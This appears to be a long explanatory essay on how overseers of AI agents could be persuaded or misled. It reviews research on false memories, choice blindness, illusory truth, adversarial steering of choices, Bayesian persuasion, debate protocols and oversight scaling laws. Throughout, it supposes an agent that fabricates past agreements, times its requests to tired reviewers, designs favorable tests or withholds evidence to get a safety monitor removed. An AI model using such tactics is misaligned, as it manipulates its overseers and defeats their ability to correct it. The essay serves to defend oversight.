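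Other researchers have tried to implant memories of whole events. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) interviewed students three times, about a week apart. The interviewers described a true event from the student's adolescence and a false one, and claimed to have information about both. They used long pauses and social pressure, and asked the students to imagine the scene. For 30 of the 60 students, the false event was a theft or an assault that had brought them into contact with the police. Shaw and Porter classified 21 of these 30, or 70 percent, as having false memories of the crime.

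Other psychologists thought the figure suspiciously high. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, had two trained judges reclassify the same transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges also got 70 percent. When they used two established schemes that separate remembering an event from believing it happened, they found false memories in only 26 to 30 percent of the students. Another 43 percent had accepted that the crime happened or formed images of it without seeming to remember it. Ordinary readers mostly agreed with the stricter classification. A separate check reported in *The Psychologist* found numerical errors in the original paper, but they did not affect the main result.

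The lower figure is close to the 22 percent that Wade and colleagues cite from a combined analysis of 423 memory reports, but researchers still disagree about what such figures measure. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which researchers told 123 adults that they had been lost in a shopping center as children. Trained coders judged that 35 percent had at least a partial memory of it. Only 14 percent of the participants said they remembered it, while another 52 percent believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Critics who reanalyzed the transcripts argued that the true rate of false memories might be as low as 4 percent, partly because many participants may have been recalling another time when they really were lost. Defenders replied that genuine memories also mix up events and leave out central details.

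This dispute matters less for an overseer than for a court. If an agent tells the engineer that she agreed last month to remove a component after an audit, the claim can mislead her as long as she believes the conversation took place, even if she cannot picture it. In both studies, more people believed in the false event than remembered it. However, people are much more easily wrong about childhood events than about last month's decisions, and the analysts in the coin-flip trial remembered most of their decisions accurately.

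A colleague who hears someone recount a false memory may not notice that it is false. Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, showed people videos of someone recounting one true and one implanted memory, and the viewers did no better than chance at identifying the false one. A record that the persuader cannot edit would be a better check than a colleague's impression of the speaker's sincerity.

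Tiredness makes people easier to persuade. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key. A week after their first session, half of the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign an otherwise accurate account of their visits that falsely said they had pressed the key. After one request, 18 percent of the rested students and 50 percent of the sleepless ones signed. When those who refused were shown the statement again, the totals rose to 39 and 68 percent.

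A second request, with no new argument, more than doubled the number of rested students who signed the statement. The experiment had no group that received only one request and then more time to think, but this is still some of the most direct laboratory evidence on the effect of persistence. It is evidence about compliance, since nobody established whether the students believed the statement. They also did not know the consequences of signing, and some may have thought a typing error too trivial to argue about.

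Most overseers will not have been awake all night, but Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, found that young adults who spent only five hours in bed each night for a week were also more likely to work misleading information into their memories. An agent that sends requests at all hours could reach reviewers in this state, even if nobody designed it to.

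### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported an experiment in which people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to give them the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants did not object at the time in 87 percent of the swaps, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

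In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg extended the trick to moral opinions. People rated their agreement with a series of moral statements, and a hidden flap then reversed the meaning of two of them. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

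People who accept a swapped answer may still have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the choice-blindness experiment with 41 people and eight swapped photographs each. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps when they happened, but correctly identified 84 percent after the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong. The ten participants who had never objected identified almost seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they had not made. Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at the ones they had chosen, even when they did not object.

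This version made swaps easier to spot, because participants looked at each picture for five seconds and no card trick hid the swap. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, participants neither reported nor later identified about a quarter of the swaps. So some people probably do miss swaps, but the original studies overstated how many.

People who notice a discrepancy and say nothing may weaken oversight as much as people who miss it. An engineer might read in the agent's summary that she had preferred the faster design, feel fairly sure that she had preferred the other, and assume that the system had a reason for recording it that way. If she then explained to a colleague why the faster design was better, she would sound sincere despite her doubts. An easy way to report small discrepancies might help her more than training to spot them.

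The new preference may not last. In a Singapore study, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people's ratings moved towards the faces they had been led to think they chose. The effect lasted minutes and had gone when the researchers retested them days or weeks later. That is much too brief to count as conversion, but a person could approve a change in that time.

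### Hearing a claim again

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in 1977. They had students rate plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart. The students' ratings of repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while their ratings of new ones did not. Many laboratories have since replicated the effect.

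Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, tested whether knowing the facts keeps people from believing repeated false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised truth ratings even among people who could correctly answer a question about the same fact. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth without always checking it against what they know.

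Repeating a statement modestly raises its average truth rating. Someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" on a false statement still judges it correctly, so the shift may have little effect on accuracy. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure made the largest difference, with each later one adding less. An agent that kept repeating that a component is redundant would therefore gain less from each later repetition.

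Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, found a simple, partial defense against repetition. When people judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, repetition no longer made them more likely to believe falsehoods they knew enough to reject, but it still did when they lacked the knowledge. An engineer who marks each of the agent's claims as checked, doubtful or unknown when it first appears might get some of the same benefit, though nobody has tested this with overseers.

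### Steering choices without an argument

A persuader can also change what people do by controlling what happens after each choice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that learned to do this.

The researchers first recorded people's choices in a simple game under ordinary conditions. They used these records to train a neural network, called the learner model, to predict a player's next choice from that player's earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against the learner model. The adversary controlled what the simulated player experienced and earned points whenever that player did what the researchers had specified. Using a simulated player allowed hundreds of thousands of training rounds, which would have been impractical with human volunteers. Finally, the researchers tested the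 trained adversary on new people. After each choice, the learner model updated its estimate of the player's state, and the adversary used that estimate to select its next move.

In one game, players chose repeatedly between a square on the left and one on the right, and a smiling face appeared when they won a cent. Before each choice, an adversary trying to steer them toward a target square decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 trials, so it could not give the target more rewards. The 157 players still chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference.

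The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target square when the player was likely to choose it. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to see them. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Every face that a player saw was accurate, but players still formed a misleading picture because the adversary controlled which facts they encountered. The feedback they received after every choice came from the persuader, so it was not ground-truth feedback.

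In another game, 139 people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was small, but it shows that a persuader can exploit weaknesses common to most people without studying each person.

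In the third game, which involved trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could hand some to the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, usually repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalize earnings, got people to hand over more and shared the proceeds. The same method could help people or exploit them, depending on what the designers rewarded.

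These results depended on having a good model of the players. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard mathematical model of learning, pushed that model towards the target square about 73 percent of the time. It pushed a model trained on human choices towards the target only 58 percent of the time. Companies that deploy AI agents may hold records of thousands of approvals and refusals, the kind of data needed to train such a model. But pressing one of two squares for a cent is very different from reviewing code. The players had no reasons to weigh and no independent way to find out how the rewards worked, whereas an engineer can run her own timing test.

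### Attitudes held as moral convictions

The political questions in Bern were general, and Franzen and Mader note that many students may never have thought about them. People might hold out better on questions they care about. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies what she calls moral convictions, attitudes that people regard as matters of fundamental right and wrong. She identifies them by asking people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. By this measure, two people may oppose the same policy equally strongly, one as a moral conviction and the other as a practical preference.

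Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing Torture*, tested whether moral convictions resist a majority. Students who opposed torture thought they were taking part in a discussion with peers who supported it. Those with stronger moral convictions moved less towards the group, both in what they told the others and in what they said privately. This remained true after the researchers controlled for other measures of how strongly the students held their view.

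The researchers measured conviction rather than assigning it, so something else about the convinced students may explain their resistance. People whose attitudes have survived earlier arguments may also be more likely to call those attitudes moral. The experiment also tested the effect of a majority's opinions more than the quality of its arguments. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty, 2019) found that people who based an attitude on morality were more open to a moral argument against it than to a practical one. An agent that told the hospital engineer how much money she could save by releasing patients' data would probably fail to persuade her. It might do better by describing a patient whose life the data could save.

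The choice-blindness experiment on moral statements supports the same conclusion, since many people defended the reverse of a principle they had just endorsed. But the experiment did not select people for strong convictions, and some may have noticed the switch and said nothing. Together these studies suggest that moral convictions are harder to change than ordinary opinions, but can still be changed.

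Mistaken convictions also resist correction, so this kind of resistance is better suited to an overseer's moral limits than to factual questions, such as whether two monitors duplicate each other.

### Preparing people for an attack

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire looked for a way to protect beliefs against later persuasion. He chose beliefs that his participants had hardly ever heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. A short essay against such a belief greatly weakened it. McGuire found that reading more arguments for the belief beforehand gave people little protection, but they resisted much better if they had first read a few weak arguments against it along with refutations. He called this inoculation because a vaccine similarly exposes the body to a weakened form of a disease.

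Inoculation also gave some protection against arguments that the refutations had not covered. This matters to an overseer, because nobody can list in advance everything a capable persuader might argue. McGuire thought the mild attack made people realize their belief was vulnerable and motivated them to defend it.

Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, combined 54 tests. Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who had received no preparation, by 0.43 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person would resist better than about two thirds of unprepared people. The advantage over people who had read only supporting arguments was about half as large. These effects are useful, but many inoculated people still change their minds.

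More recent programs use short texts, videos or games to teach people to recognize manipulative techniques, such as false dilemmas and emotional language. These programs could also make people distrust everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed studies of several such games and concluded that players became more inclined to call any news item false, without getting better at telling true from false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments on a wider range of programs and found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable content, with no general increase in suspicion. The second result draws on much more data. But it may not extend to a persuader that makes an honest case for a bad proposal, because such a case may lack the visible signs of manipulation that news headlines usually carry.

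The protection that training gives against misinformation fades over time, as Maertens and colleagues (2025) found in five experiments with 11,759 participants in all (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*). Texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer. An employer who trained overseers only when they were hired could therefore expect little protection by the end of the year.

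### From an hour with strangers to months at work

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who had never met the people influencing them and had little to lose by giving in. Ethics rules also limit how hard researchers can push participants. Kassin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which suggestibility, the tendency to accept what a questioner implies, was linked to false confession more than three times as strongly in field studies as in experiments. Researchers in the field studies often could not establish whether a confession was false, but the limited pressure in the laboratory may also have hidden differences between people.

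Real interrogations are much longer. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* cites an analysis of proven false confessions in which the interrogations averaged 16 hours. A few of the resulting beliefs lasted far longer than any produced in a laboratory. Kassin and colleagues describe six people in Nebraska who were wrongly convicted of a murder. Four had confessed after a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories. Two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing when DNA evidence cleared them twenty years later. Such cases show that extreme pressure can produce lasting false beliefs, but not how often it does.

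It isn't clear whether months of ordinary pressure would do more harm than an hour. Some of Frenda's students signed at the second request after refusing the first, and repetition makes claims feel truer. But in Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people became more likely to speak up as the swaps went on, apparently because they grew surer that something was wrong. An overseer who catches an agent in one error may also start to check it more closely, but an agent that is nearly always right would give her few errors to catch.

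Trained staff have advantages that Asch's participants lacked. They know the subject, can take time over a decision, and can consult colleagues who have run their own tests. They also have disadvantages, since they depend on the system to do their work and may have defended its earlier decisions to their managers. No experiment described here followed professionals for months while a persuader learned from each refusal, so these experiments don't show whether the advantages or the disadvantages would matter more.

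## What theory says about judging a better-informed arguer

Many of the laboratory failures were errors of reasoning, such as trusting a claim more because it was familiar. An overseer who never made such errors could still reach the conclusion a persuader wanted. Economists have worked out how far a persuader can sway a judge who reasons perfectly but knows less. Computer scientists have looked for rules of argument that would let such a judge reach the right answer anyway.

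### A rational judge who convicts too often

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who only wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor cannot lie or hide anything, because the law makes him report the full result of his investigation. But he decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the judge knows what he chose and why.

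A thorough investigation would lead her to convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that flags every guilty defendant and some innocent ones too. If it flags each innocent defendant with probability *x*, then by Bayes's rule the judge's belief that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The prosecutor wants *x* to be as large as possible, but a flag achieves nothing if this belief falls below one half. The belief equals one half when 0.7*x* = 0.3, so he sets *x* at 3/7.

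| Out of 100 defendants | Flagged, so convicted | Not flagged, so acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty. This is not a mistake, since each flagged defendant is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent. She is right about 70 of the 100, the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. But her judgment is not robust, because her accuracy on innocent defendants, where the prosecutor argues for the wrong answer, falls from 100 to 57 percent.

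An AI agent that designs its own tests could do the same to the hospital engineer. Suppose 30 percent of the components it wants to remove are redundant, and its test passes all of these and three sevenths of the rest. Suppose also that she approves every removal that is at least as likely to be safe as not. Half of her approvals would be wrong, even though she had seen every result.

She would do better to demand more than even odds. If she approved only when she was 90 percent sure, a test that passed all 30 redundant components could pass only about 3 of the other 70 before she stopped trusting it. A strict standard forces the persuader to offer a more informative test. The persuader also has to know the standard. Robertson, who extended the example to a judge with an aversion to convicting the innocent, found that the prosecutor's success depends on knowing precisely how strong that aversion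 is. A flag that brings the judge to 50 percent is useless if she requires 51. But an agent with a record of hundreds of her approvals could estimate her standard quite well.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could not do better against this judge with any other form of communication, even one that allows lying. Sixty percent is therefore the most he can get from someone who reasons perfectly, but that limit isn't guaranteed to hold for real judges.

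### When hiding evidence fails

An older result is more encouraging. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each found that a persuader who must tell the truth, but can leave some of it out, may be unable to hide anything from a sceptical audience. Economists call this "unravelling". *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews the theory as it applies to sellers and buyers.

Suppose the engineer's agent has graded the other monitor from 1 to 10 on how well it could replace the component, with every grade equally likely. The agent wants her to think the grade is high. It can show her the grade or stay silent, but it cannot fake one. If she took silence to mean an average grade of 5.5, an agent with a 6 or better would gain by showing it. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so an agent with a 4 or 5 would show it too. By the same reasoning, an agent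 with a 3 would show it, and then so would an agent with a 2. Only an agent with a 1 gains nothing by showing its grade, so the engineer can correctly take silence to mean a 1.

For this to work, the engineer must be able to verify whatever the agent shows her, and she must know which way it wants to push her and that it has a result. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) explain in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that unravelling stops if the persuader may have no evidence, because silence then has an innocent explanation. If there were a 50% chance that the agent had run no test, it could hide any grade from 1 to 4, and the engineer would rationally treat silence as a grade of about 4.6. A log of every test the agent runs would remove this excuse.

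If disclosing evidence takes money or effort, a persuader will keep back results that would help its case only a little. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a second persuader can then leave the judge worse off, even if the two want opposite things. Each expects the other's evidence to pull the judge towards the truth anyway, so each has less reason to disclose its own. If concealment is harder than disclosure, for example because auditors punish anyone they catch withholding evidence, a second persuader always helps. An employer that wants two AI systems to check each other should therefore make disclosure easy and penalize concealment.

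Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a well-informed and sceptical judge may not need competing persuaders. Competition does not generally make up for a judge's lack of these advantages, but it can if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

People are often not sceptical enough about what an arguer withholds. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory disclosure game. Senders showed favorable information and withheld the rest, as the theory predicts, but many receivers underestimated how unfavorable the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer would seldom get such feedback, since she may never learn what an agent left out.

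Unravelling does not protect the judge from the prosecutor either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may withhold results, as long as the judge can verify what he reports and knows which investigation he chose. The evidence she needs does not exist, because nobody ran the test that would have produced it. Requiring an agent to disclose everything would leave the engineer with the same problem unless she, or someone independent of the agent, chose some of the tests.

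### Why checking can be easier than finding

An overseer can sometimes check a system's answer without knowing as much as the system does. For example, a person working by hand to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 might try two dozen primes before finding one that divides it. If an AI system answers "89 and 97", the person can check this with a single multiplication, and the result doesn't depend on the system's eloquence or motives.

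*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this to the distinction in computer science between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. But many claims an overseer must judge come with no such solution. If the agent says that no fault will escape the other monitor, for example, the engineer has no solution to check. A single escaped fault would disprove the claim, though, and she could probably confirm the fault if somebody found it for her.

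### Setting one AI system against another

Irving and colleagues proposed having a second AI system find faults. In their version of debate, two systems, each trained to win, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In one example, the systems debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

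The judge follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters play well, she can use the result to draw conclusions about the rest. For example, they might debate how many primes there are below 2²⁰, or about a million. Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice divides it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

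Irving and colleagues proved that a judge capable only of quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge gets the final step right. The judge also needs access to the disputed fact. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

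For ordinary questions, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think this needs testing in each setting, and other researchers have since tried it with human judges.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins the prime-counting debate only because he can count the primes himself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which he cannot do the calculation he needs. The debate is about whether a number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that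 she is wrong about some range, but Bob would have to factor the number to say which one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that contains no factor and lose.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, the judge sees a long argument in which every step she examines looks sound, and a critic insists that it contains an error but can't point to it. A dishonest critic of a correct argument would look much the same to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not limited to number theory.

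*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing to win. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is difficult because an AI system's own computation may be short while the version a person could follow is too long to produce.

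In the 2025 proposal, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until a human judges the last one. Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks, his estimate will probably be off by only 10 points, or by about 1 point if she obfuscates again in the next round. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from everyone, including herself.

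Some correct arguments also lose. Bob can defeat an argument by doubting many of its parts slightly, so an honest Alice needs one that survives small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An earlier version of their paper defined it incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that three of them later found and fixed. Under the corrected theorem, an honest estimator can win on average, across many questions, with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's, but the right result is not guaranteed in every debate.

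Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, extended the guarantee to individual questions and simplified the rules. Bob may either win the debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of her smaller claims to dispute. Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do, and the majority is really against her, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples. A paper that Bob picks at random from the 66 has about one chance in four of being false, and ten independent picks would expose her about 95 percent of the time. If she says that 50 papers support her, a single false one could overturn the result, and ten picks would find it only 18 percent of the time. Under the new rules, Bob can win that debate by showing that her argument relies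 on so narrow a margin.

The engineer could use this distinction without staging a debate. A few random checks can be enough to make an argument convincing if it has plenty of separate support. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold deserves more suspicion. Even if each step were independently 99 percent likely to be right, the whole chain would have only about a 61 percent chance of holding.

The difficulty grows with the depth of the argument. If each level gives Bob one chance in four, three levels give him one in 64. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do fundamentally better if it uses people's answers without assuming anything about how they reach them. All of these theorems also assume that the judge answers the last question correctly and that the two debaters compete rather than cooperate to fool her.

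### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how often a weaker overseer succeeds as the gap between it and the system grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to get past it, and score both with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

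where *H* and *G* are the two players' ratings at the particular task. Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

In the model, skill at a task is distinct from general capability. Extra capability makes no difference until a player is good enough to attempt the task. Skill then rises in a straight line as capability increases and finally levels off, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw, however clever they are. This leveling off suggests why checkable judgments should hold up best. Once the engineer can run a sound timing test, a more capable agent cannot change the software's speed by arguing about it.

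Engels and colleagues also consider oversight in stages, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points more capable than the first Guard, but the task favors Guards by 200 points, leaving a gap of 300. If skill rises point for point with capability, the Guard wins a single contest about 15 percent of the time. With one system halfway between them, each contest has a gap of only 50 points, and the Guard wins 43 percent of the time. Both contests must be won, which happens about 18 percent of the time, only slightly more often than with a single contest. With three stages the figure falls to 16 percent, because there are more chances to fail.

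The researchers fitted the model to contests between language models available in early 2025. At a general gap of 400 points, and with the best number of stages, they estimated these rates of success:

| Game | What the Guard had to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
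| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 percent, which makes the figure for debate less reassuring. A more useful finding is that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. None of the numbers is a forecast for human overseers. The Guards were AI models, the researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The calculation for several stages also assumes that a failure at one stage has no effect on the next.

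### Refusing to act on what one cannot check

If a capable persuader can construct an argument whose flaw nobody can find, an overseer might decide never to act on an argument she cannot check, however convincing it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) formally describes a similar policy, in which a person reviews a single model's answer and accepts or rejects it based only on whether it passes a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

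The policy protects the overseer because a more eloquent argument gains the agent nothing unless it also passes a check. She doesn't have to find a flaw in the argument, or even believe that it has one. She can admit that she has no answer and still refuse, so she doesn't have to win a debate against a stronger opponent.

A persistent agent can still defeat the policy by making many attempts. Suppose a false claim has a 20 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, and so a 0.8 percent chance of passing all three. An agent that submitted fifty different false claims would have about a 33 percent chance of getting at least one through. The engineer would need to count the attempts and apply a stricter standard to later ones. The checks must also be independent of one another and of the agent. Three tests that miss the same errors are no better than one, and a test that the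 agent designed may favor the agent's claims, as the prosecutor's investigation favored conviction.

The policy makes her refuse every good proposal that she cannot check. If the agent is right about 95 percent of such proposals, and each good one is worth one unit, refusing them all is better only if a bad one does more than 19 units of harm, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. The policy would be absurd for a change to a menu's color, but the harm from removing a monitor could easily be hundreds of times the benefit. The 95 percent figure is also doubtful, because it comes from proposals that somebody eventually checked, and an agent that wanted to mislead her would use the ones that nobody checks.

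Refusing also works only if doing nothing is safe. If the agent reports that attackers are already inside the hospital's network and proposes a repair that would take a week to verify, refusing could be the most dangerous choice. A hostile agent could also exploit the policy by presenting a good repair in a form she cannot check, so that she rejects it. She would need to choose an emergency fallback in advance, such as disconnecting the affected machines, that does not depend on the agent telling the truth.

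The policy works poorly for attitudinal judgments. They have no agreed test, so an engineer who applied the policy strictly could never let an argument change her mind about one. Such strictness may suit a moral limit but few other questions.

She could soften the rule by letting an uncheckable argument change what she investigates, but not what she approves. If the agent makes a striking case that the component is redundant, she can ask for a trial on a few machines with the old monitor still running. She should settle what counts as a check before the agent begins to argue. Otherwise, the agent can argue instead that she has already checked enough.

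## Experiments in which AI tries to change minds in one conversation

An overseer who refuses to act on arguments she cannot check may still come to believe them. Researchers have measured how much an AI system can change people's beliefs in one conversation. They usually give the system a side to argue and ask people for their opinion before and after. Most of these experiments are about politics, but some cover facts, purchases and moral judgments.

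### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems against champion debaters, whom the systems beat, and against several other groups. They analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI system.

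As an active control, some participants instead chatted with an AI system about a neutral, non-political subject. People who are asked twice can give different ratings even if nobody argues with them in between. The percentage-point shift excludes this drift by comparing the two groups after their conversations. If similar people ended at 62 after a persuasive conversation and at 49 after a neutral one, the shift would be 13 points.

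The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points, and every group of human persuaders shifted it by less.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

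The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The tournament winners were the best 87 of 1,154 lay people after four rounds. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The most persuasive members of these groups could win up to £1,000.

Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

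In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### The quantity of information

The AI systems wrote far more than the debaters and replied almost instantly. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the length of a debater's message. With these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood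 them also fell, but only about half as much.

Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims closely predicted how far people's views shifted. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, less than half as many as the slowed AI, and were just as persuasive. The restriction on the AI also changed speed and length together, so their effects can't be separated. People may have yielded to the number of claims, or the rapid messages may have left them less chance to think of objections.

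*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found a similar result. It tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues, and gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, shifted opinion less than the simple instruction did.

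Giving the models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party, increased their persuasive effect by a surprisingly small amount, less than half a point on average. This is weak reassurance for an engineer who has worked with the same agent for a year, because that agent would have information the experiment did not test, such as which of its arguments she had accepted before.

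### Persuasive and less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when instructed to use information, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and then sent that reply. For a small and a large open-source model, this added an average of 2.3 points to the shift in opinion and slightly raised the share of inaccurate claims.

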